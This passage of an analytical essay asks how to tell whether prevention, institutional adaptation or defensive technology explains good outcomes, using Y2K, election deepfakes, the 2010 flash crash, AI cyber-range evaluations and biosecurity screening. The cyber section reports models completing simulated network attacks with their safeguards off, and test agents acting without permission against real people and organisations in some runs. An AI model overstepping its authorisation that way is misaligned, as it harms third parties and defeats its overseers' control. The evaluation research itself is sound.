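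Another reply is that countries that spent little used fixes that others had paid for. Quiggin doubts this, because the official account was that organisations had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and save its money. The reply is more plausible for software that many countries bought from the same company, since one correction could protect all of them, than for programs that a single bank had written for itself. If the reply is right, Italy may have avoided trouble without spending much because the United States had paid for repairs, so Italy's experience does not show that the world could have done without them.

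The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion reported that over 70% of surveyed companies had Y2K glitches before the new year, almost none of which the public noticed. Quiggin's later look back, *Y2K*, acknowledges that programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that fixed many bugs. The bugs were real, but the surveys also support his view that people could often fix them after they appeared.

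Quiggin argues that the experience of 1999 should have settled the matter in advance. The consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, which implied nearly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, he considers zero the best estimate for 2000, even without further repairs. But a count of zero is compatible with a modest risk. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, and they were independent, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number in 2000 would have been between five and six. Many organisations had also repaired their most important systems by then, so the results from 1999 are weak evidence of what would have happened without any repairs.

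The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Quiggin would also have repaired the few systems that could not stop even briefly. Italy concentrated its limited efforts on critical systems, so comparing it with Australia mostly tests the value of repairing everything else. The evidence on that narrower question favours Quiggin, though shared fixes weaken it. It does not show what would have happened if nobody had repaired the critical systems.

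### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and more than 800 scholarly papers discuss it (Roese and Vohs, *Hindsight Bias*, 2012). People may misremember their own earlier estimates, come to believe that the outcome was inevitable, or feel that they personally saw it coming. They also tend to settle on one cause and stop looking for others. After a calm 2036, an official who had thought a run of AI agents quite likely may sincerely remember always thinking it very unlikely.

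The wording of a question can reduce the effect. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically, the two questions have the same answer, but Lebow reports that the experts saw substantially more room for other outcomes when asked about the violent ones.

In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis also showed less hindsight bias about the correct one. But counterfactuals can make the bias worse if they draw attention to a single satisfying cause. An official who repeats that "without our approval rules there would have been a run" may become more convinced that the rules made a calm decade inevitable.

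The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes the threat look imaginary. This can happen without hindsight bias, because a serious threat with effective protection and a weak threat with no protection can both end without harm, and no one could tell them apart from that outcome alone.

This ambiguity can lead to two opposite mistakes. Voters may refuse to pay for a protection because nothing has happened, even though the protection is why nothing happened. Officials can also defend a useless programme indefinitely. Quiggin points out that people who recommended full Y2K repairs ran little risk, since they could always credit a quiet new year to their own work. Someone who recommended waiting would have saved money at best and taken the blame for any failure. He notes that nobody seriously evaluated the repairs afterwards. Australia's official account was a 17-page report that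 did not compare costs and benefits.

### Telling prevention from a weak threat

Because a quiet result fits both explanations, an analyst needs evidence that would look different depending on which is true. A similar but unprotected place can provide it. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking Y2K was equally likely to be a serious threat or a weak one. A country like Italy had, say, a 20% chance of a calm new year if the threat was serious and a 95% chance if it was weak. After a calm new year there, the analyst should be about 83% sure that the threat was weak. But if shared fixes could have protected Italy, its chance of calm under a serious threat might have been 60%, and the analyst should be only about 61% sure. Ten more quiet countries would add little if all of them relied on the same fixes.

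Analysts can also test the threat with the protection removed. Before 2000, a company could copy an unrepaired payroll program to a spare computer and set the clock forward. A crash that stopped all payments would have been much better evidence of a serious threat than a count of corrected bugs, since most of the bugs may have been harmless. The payments authority could similarly release test agents into a copy of the banking system with its defensive software switched off. This would provide better evidence than a log of blocked attacks, because some of those attacks would have failed anyway.

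Chance sometimes gives analysts a useful comparison. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds depends largely on luck, so differences in what followed are probably due to the leader's death. If the 2031 rule delayed only transfers above a fixed amount, analysts could compare transfers just above and just below the limit, as long as agents had not learned to split large transfers into smaller ones.

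Predictions recorded in advance are useful because hindsight cannot alter them. Before the date change, the Australian Treasury took a calm view of Y2K and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. Its forecast turned out well and deserves some credit, but a single correct forecast could be luck, and the Treasury made it while organisations were already repairing their systems.

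Comparison is hardest when a threat affects the whole world at once. Historians have this problem when they ask why no nuclear war has followed the spread of nuclear weapons to several countries. Newman and colleagues also had no real world with continued CFC production to compare with ours, but they could simulate one using well-tested chemistry. No equally reliable model exists of how banks, depositors and AI agents would have behaved without a given rule, so an analyst of the payment system would depend more on partial comparisons, such as with countries that adopted the rule late or banks exempt from it.

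## Institutional adaptation as an explanation of good outcomes

Institutional adaptation means changes in rules, habits and organisations that reduce harm once a technology is in use. The 2031 rule that delays large transfers by AI agents is an example, and so is customers learning to check what their agents have paid for. Depositors' inertia doesn't count because it existed before the agents did.

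For adaptation to work, somebody has to notice the harm, somebody has to be responsible for dealing with it, and people have to change what they do, all before the harm has spread too far. Suppose criminals learn to trick payment agents, and losses double every week. If the banks need ten weeks to notice the fraud, agree on who must act and change their software, weekly losses will have grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰), compared with 32-fold if they need five weeks.

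Anyone who credits adaptation with a good outcome has to show that institutions changed after the technology arrived, and that the harm would have been worse without those changes. Elections and automated trading both have records long enough to check this.

### AI-generated fakes in the 2024 elections

Almost two billion people were expected to vote in 2024, and many observers feared that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, recordings or videos of things that never happened) would mislead voters. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. In a survey of AI researchers cited in *Don't Panic Yet*, also published by the institute, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI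 and the spread of false information. Early that year, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, as Carr and Köhler recount in *AI-pocalypse*.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, reported in May 2024 that AI interference had occurred in only 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It later found no meaningful effect on that summer's results in the UK, France or the European Parliament, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The US presidential campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, but Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's view that the volume was still "relatively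 moderate".

The institute's researcher Sam Stockwell later told a parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024. His *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* gives two main reasons. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it.

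This is weaker than a finding of no effect. A fake that changed one vote in 200 could decide a close election, and researchers who count viral posts would probably miss it. Stockwell also describes harms that would not show up in election results. Some voters could not tell whether election material was authentic. One British candidate suffered online abuse after a profile picture that looked AI-edited started a false rumour that the candidacy was fake. Deepfake pornography distressed female politicians and may discourage other women from standing.

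Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 fakes that the magazine WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections. They judged whether the makers intended to deceive anyone and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. In 39 cases they found no deceptive intent. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. For the other 39, they estimated that people could have made something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars, for instance by hiring a voice actor. They also cite a count of false claims about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

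Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in advance that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and they deserve credit for that. But they were also judging their own forecast, and they acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. The missing cases may also differ from the recorded ones, since an undetected fake would never enter the database.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report appeared online in which the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, seemed to quit the race. The video had more than 30,000 views before its removal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*. Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission, and international election observers at ODIHR (2026) reported that she went on to win a majority of first-preference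 votes. Her margin was so large that the video could have cost her many votes without changing the result, so this case is a poor test. The commission's head now considers further fakes of Irish politicians "inevitable", according to Irish Examiner's *AI deepfakes and misinformation surrounding elections 'inevitable', says electoral commission CEO*.

*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes other uses of AI that year in financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to pick up.

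American campaigns adopted AI quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found $50,000 worth of AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 election cycle. By October 2026 it had found 220 advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the November midterms, its estimate was at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

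More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Analysts and strategists told KPBS that the advertisements made little difference. One strategist thought this could be because many of them were absurd, such as one that showed several Democrats plotting inside a Trojan horse. Nobody measured the effect, so these are opinions. The losing candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements, and campaigns that are behind may be more willing to experiment.

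### Why the fakes seem to have done so little

Institutions may have adapted, the tools may have been too weak, or false content may already have been so cheap that AI added little.

UK institutions had changed little before the 2024 election. Stockwell told the committee that much of the electoral law predated AI and that regulators might lack the powers and resources to handle serious threats. Disclosure rules have also had little effect in the US. About 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements by the 2026 midterms, though some did not require a disclaimer. According to Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, only about a quarter of the AI-generated advertisements disclosed how they were made. More labels might not have helped, since Bengio and colleagues report that labelling has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

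Institutions may have helped more by making deception risky. A street magician made the Biden recording in 20 minutes for $1, but the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and no one repeated the trick, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. It contrasts this explanation with those based on the quality, cost or distribution of fakes, including Kapoor and Narayanan's.

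Even so, rules against such phone calls had existed for years before the Biden recording. Old laws that happen to cover a new harm do offer protection, but they don't show that institutions can adapt quickly. AI companies provide a better example. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an attempt by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated news stories by seven imaginary reporters. However, legitimate outlets had already published some of the operatives' work.

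If the fakes of 2024 failed because the tools were weak, better tools should do more harm. The 2026 midterms did not test this properly, because many voters still found the advertisements obviously fake. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell fake from real.

Older fakes were already cheap to make, which probably explains most of what happened in 2024. This fits the large number of cheap fakes and can explain why researchers found no measurable effect in countries with very different rules. Kapoor and Narayanan add that false claims appeal mainly to people who already agree with them, so more fakes mostly compete for the same audience. Nobody designed this limit on harm, just as nobody designed depositors' inertia. The limit also means only that AI made misinformation little worse, and ordinary misinformation may still have badly misled voters.

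Researchers could compare similar elections in states with and without deepfake laws to help show how much adaptation contributed, but they would also need to check whether campaigns had switched to deceiving people without AI.

### What more persuasive AI changes

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The results of earlier experiments were less alarming, at least for written messages. The table lists three of these experiments, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, with changes in people's beliefs in percentage points.

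| Experiment | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written messages on policy issues | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Written political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Conversations about trivia | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

AI was about as persuasive as people in writing but almost twice as persuasive in conversation. The comparison is rough, because people may give up a belief about trivia more easily than a political one, but it is still a reason to doubt that the experience of 2024 applies to conversations. A fake photograph made with AI serves much the same purpose as one made with older software, but a skilled persuader for every voter has never been cheap. Paying canvassers $20 an hour to spend ten minutes with each of 100,000 voters would cost about $333,000 in wages alone. AI would cost $5,000 if it could do the work for five cents a conversation.

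The campaign would still have to get voters to take part. Bengio and colleagues note that reaching people often costs more than producing the content, and that people outside the laboratory have more to lose from a false belief and may hear competing views. They also found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or unusually effective in practice.

However, some voters now start conversations with chatbots themselves. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five respondents planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Groups on the left and right have begun studying how chatbots describe candidates, and at least one recommends ways to influence the answers. Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Before an election in Scotland in May 2026, they answered 34% of election questions incorrectly, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled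 Information Challenge*. But Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories.

The 2024 record is therefore reasonable evidence that static fakes will continue to add little to older ones, but because the reviews mostly counted images, recordings and videos, it is poor evidence about personal conversations with persuasive AI.

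### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated trading provides a clearer record of adaptation. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell by another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. US securities and derivatives regulators reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint report that September. A fund manager had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly back and forth. This increased the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

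None of these programs was anywhere near AGI. The selling program followed a simple rule, and much of the damage came from how the programs interacted.

At about 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Trading in many individual shares, which had no similar safeguard, remained chaotic for about another 15 minutes. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from recent values.

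The contrast between the two markets is some evidence that the pause helped, though they also differed in other ways. The exchange had installed the safeguard before the crash, and institutions adapted afterwards. In June 2010, exchanges began using circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing these with price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average. The 2010 crash had not reached the threshold for stopping the whole market, and regulators also lowered that threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

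All the steps of adaptation are visible here. Everyone could see the crash, regulators had clear authority over the exchanges, and the exchanges changed their practice within weeks. The benefit of the new rules is harder to judge. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, and critics argued that the halts added to the confusion because traders could not value a fund properly while trading in its shares kept stopping. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days. Trading resumed each time, but prices continued to fall until later that month. A short pause gives people time to look for errors and find buyers, but prices can still fall afterwards if investors have good reason to sell.

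China's experience shows that a badly designed circuit breaker may do harm. A market-wide rule introduced there in January 2016 closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before the limit stops them. The US market has not had an identical repeat of the 2010 crash, but such crashes were also rare before the new rules.

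The flash crash disrupted markets severely but was not a catastrophe, because prices recovered and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Regulators then had weeks to work out what to do. If a similar failure caused irreversible harm within minutes, a rule adopted weeks later would come too late, and only protections already in place, like the five-second pause, could help.

### The case for relying on adaptation

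Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that societies will have to adapt because controlling AI systems at the source will become less effective. As training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to build powerful systems and deploy them without safeguards. According to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Milan Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), Bernardi's group proposes tracing the chain of events from AI to a particular harm and looking for places to intervene. The group's recommendations include AI-enhanced cyber defense.

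In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think institutions will have time to adapt. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Developers first have to turn an invention into a product, then people have to adopt it, and organisations, laws and norms have to change around it. Failures in use slow this process and teach people what to fix. For example, a hospital tool that had seemed accurate in internal tests missed two thirds of sepsis cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to keep people in charge of AI systems, because poorly controlled ones will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

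The rapid growth of AI-generated political advertising weakens this argument but does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption, and a campaign risks little by running a silly advertisement. But if an advertisement misleads voters, most of the harm falls on other people. This suggests that adoption may be slow only where users are harmed by their own mistakes or the law makes them liable for harm to others. The flash crash raises a separate problem, since it took only minutes even though exchanges had introduced electronic trading over many years.

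Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. The donation results are some evidence against this prediction, but people who give money to a cause they like may not be acting against their interests.

The optimistic view also assumes that societies will resist the temptation to remove human supervision and neglect other safety measures, as Second Thoughts points out. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that institutions can learn in their usual way. The organisations that manage nuclear accidents and epidemics built trust and common procedures over decades. If AI failures are more severe and leave less time to respond, learning from each one may be too slow or too harmful. Mengesha also expects companies to underinvest in resilience, since they would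 pay for it while others received most of the benefits.

### Measuring a society's capacity to adapt

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* is meant to measure, before any harm from AI occurs, how well a country could deal with it. It uses three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how much a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources for responding to and recovering from a shock, such as security specialists and emergency plans. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as security standards and training for future specialists.

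In a trial on Australia, Milan Gandhi and colleagues identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and screening for purchases of chemical and biological materials. They did not attempt an overall score. They found it hard to judge whether Australia was doing well enough because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience, and many of their data sources were rankings of countries.

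They also considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. They rejected this definition because it would be difficult to apply, but an analyst needs to know something close to that harm before crediting adaptation with a good outcome. If indicators only record what a country has, even the useless yearly conference on AI payments could improve the country's score.

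*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. A company increases vulnerability when critical services come to depend on its agents. It can improve coping capacity by giving customers tools to detect failures and recover from them, and adaptive capacity by testing its agents and reporting what went wrong. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of the company's stated policies than of how well those policies work. They also warn that talk of resilience can shift responsibility to the people who have to live with a technology.

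Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against harms from AI. Weaknesses in one area can also undermine protection in another. For example, after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because staff could not get to work.

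Spending on resilience is also small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of that is for technical work on resilience.

Governments could test some measures without waiting for a disaster. Another Alan Turing Institute report urged the UK to prepare a plan for AI-generated disinformation after terrorist attacks and other crises (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Officials could rehearse such a plan by releasing fakes into a closed simulation without warning the staff taking part. They could measure how long it took someone to notice, how long it took to establish who was responsible, and how far the fakes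 spread before a correction reached the people who had seen them.

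## Defensive technology as an explanation of good outcomes

Defensive technology means tools that make attacks less likely to succeed or limit the damage when they do. Examples include the software that detects rogue payment agents and air filters that slow the spread of a virus. Such tools can react faster than a regulator can write a rule, though people often still have to act on what the tools detect.

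### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that societies should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and differential (advancing some technologies faster than others). His model is Switzerland, which he thinks survived with very little central power partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people may need a strong protector, who can then become a danger to them.

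Buterin applies the idea to physical infrastructure, infectious disease, computer security and information. He separates information from computer security because people can usually agree on who the attacker is when someone breaks into an account, but often can't when someone spreads a disputed claim. He accepts that some technologies will be hard to classify as offensive or defensive.

His update, *d/acc* (2025), contains a success story about a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect the virus a day after scientists sequence it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months.

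To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others and filtering halves that to two. If the 60% who follow the advice infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. With the advice alone the average would be 1.6, and with filtering alone it would be 2, so the outbreak would grow in either case. The filters and the public's cooperation would therefore each pass the but-for test.

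The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that these defenses would arrive too late. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to put filters in every building. He proposed two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability is not enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

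Buterin considers both measures temporary, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. Defenses would have to be ready by then.

### When a defense deserves the credit

A defensive tool helps explain a good outcome only if it existed in time, was in use where the attacks came, and stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose criminals send rogue agents against 100 banks in 2035. The detection software is ready, but only 60 of the banks have installed it, and it blocks 30 of the attacks on them. Six of those 30 would have failed anyway because the agents had the wrong account details, so the software prevented 24 thefts. If the country still avoided a catastrophe, the explanation also has to cover what happened in the other 70 attacks.

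### Simulated attacks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Neither network had active defenders. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder test, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

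| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

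The December figures come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

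The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

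If companies with similar automated protection escaped serious attacks in 2026, that protection was probably not the main reason, because it did not stop either of the strongest models tested. More likely, attackers could not use such models without safeguards, security staff would have caught them, or few people tried. The protection may still have worked against weaker attackers, since an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. AISI could check this by running the older model on the same network with the defenses removed.

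### Restricted access and real incidents

Anthropic gave a limited group of defensive partners access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). It did not release the model to the public. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the cost of the initiative at more than $100 million and describes its aim as securing the world's most critical software. OpenAI instead released public versions of its Astra models with guardrails against cyberattacks.

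Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools, though the restriction does not itself fix any. Epoch AI reports that sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Some point out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

GPT-5.5 is a comparison case, like Italy in the debate about Y2K. If GPT-5.5 was similar to Anthropic's model and caused no disaster, the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought. But OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented misuse, and criminals may need months to build an operation around a new model. The comparison therefore lowers confidence that the restriction was necessary, but it does not show that an unrestricted release would have been safe.

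There were real incidents too. Engadget reported that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. It didn't say what the AI did, so we can't tell which defense failed. In August, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

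AI also helps defenders find flaws. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances with recent models, but it gives no counts. A known flaw remains dangerous until a developer writes a fix, or patch, and users install it. To judge the benefit, an analyst would therefore need to know how many flaws AI had found in a given set of programs, how many of those the developers had patched, and how long users took to install the patches. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", but this target does not show how quickly they do it.

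### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments cannot keep people from getting a dangerous capability indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has achieved it. A government can monitor the few companies that build the largest models, but to stop everyone from using AI with a given level of hacking skill, it would have to monitor more and more people as ordinary computers became able to run such models.

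Toner wants governments to use the buffer to strengthen society's defenses. They could help operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure improve security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or predicting a dangerous capability sooner so that preparation starts earlier.

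AISI has measured something close to this buffer for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In June, an AISI official estimated it at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

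If the lag of four to seven months also held for the strongest models, open models would have matched Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps in ability. The buffer could also be shorter than the lag, because attackers may steal a closed model or get around its safeguards. Once an open model is released, its developer can't withdraw it, and anyone can try to remove its safeguards.

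### Can defenders patch in time?

The patching figures here are assumptions, because AISI gives no measured patching times to compare with this lag. Suppose defenders need 30 days with a new closed model to find a serious flaw in software that 1,000 banks use, and the software's developer needs another 45 days to write a patch. Suppose also that every 60 days after that, half of the remaining unpatched banks install it. The table shows how many banks are still exposed when an open model with the same ability appears, counting each month as 30 days.

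| Length of buffer | Days between patch and open model | Banks still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 45 | 595 |
| 6 months | 105 | 297 |
| 7 months | 135 | 210 |
| 10 months | 225 | 74 |

For the four-month buffer, the calculation is 1,000 × 0.5^(45/60), or about 595. When the buffer was 6 to 10 months, 74 to 297 banks would have been exposed at its end. With a buffer of 4 to 7 months, 210 to 595 banks are exposed at its end. If every bank patched within a day, as the NCSC's advice implies, almost none would be exposed in any row. But installing patches promptly would not help if finding the flaw and writing the patch took longer than the buffer.

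Some people reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers. AISI's figures partly support this. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means defenders' models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling every eight months. At that rate, the lead of 6 to 10 months measured that year means tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. By this rough measure, the defenders' technical lead has not shrunk, even though their lead in time has.

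But banks still need time to test and install patches, and faster AI progress does not necessarily speed this up. Toner accepts that the best models can help defend against weaker ones in some cases, but treats this as only part of the preparation. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. She does not expect her approach to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

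### Biology: a good result without a defense

Biological weapons show how easily a defense can get credit for a good outcome it may not have caused. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

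This is reassuring about the models, which dated from mid-2025. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of the model. The trial therefore does not rule out that the model nearly doubled the novices' chance of success. Newer models may also give better help.

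The result is not evidence either way on whether DNA synthesis screening works. Companies that make DNA to order screen by checking what a customer has requested, and often who the customer is, before they ship it. The novices mostly failed with or without a language model, because the work was hard and the model gave little help. Someone who knew only that few novices succeeded and that suppliers screen orders might credit the screening. That would be the same mistake as crediting a bank's software with stopping an attack that failed because it had the wrong account details.

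Screening orders for genetic material could plausibly contribute to good outcomes because it puts a check between a design on a computer and the physical material. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that a person could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the material within five days. Toner suggests expanding measures like the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI. Milan Gandhi and colleagues count screening as an indicator of a country's capacity to adapt, and also suggest using AI to improve it. But neither they nor Toner report how many dangerous orders screening stops, which cannot be inferred from the existence of a rule.

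A better test would be for authorised inspectors to place harmless orders designed to trigger the checks and count how many suppliers filled them. The results could overstate the protection, though. Suppose suppliers that handle 90% of orders screen them and catch 95% of the suspicious ones. If inspectors spread their orders in proportion to each supplier's business, screening would stop about 86% (0.90 × 0.95). A real attacker who looked for a supplier without screening could succeed much more than 14% of the time, so coverage matters most among the suppliers attackers are likely to try.

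The cyber buffer may also be a poor guide to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its measurements. Toner thought that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote her essay. A government could buy protective equipment fairly quickly, but some of the defenses she proposes, such as a universal flu vaccine, could take far longer than seven months to develop. Work on those would have to begin well before a dangerous model appears.

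### Tools that help attackers too

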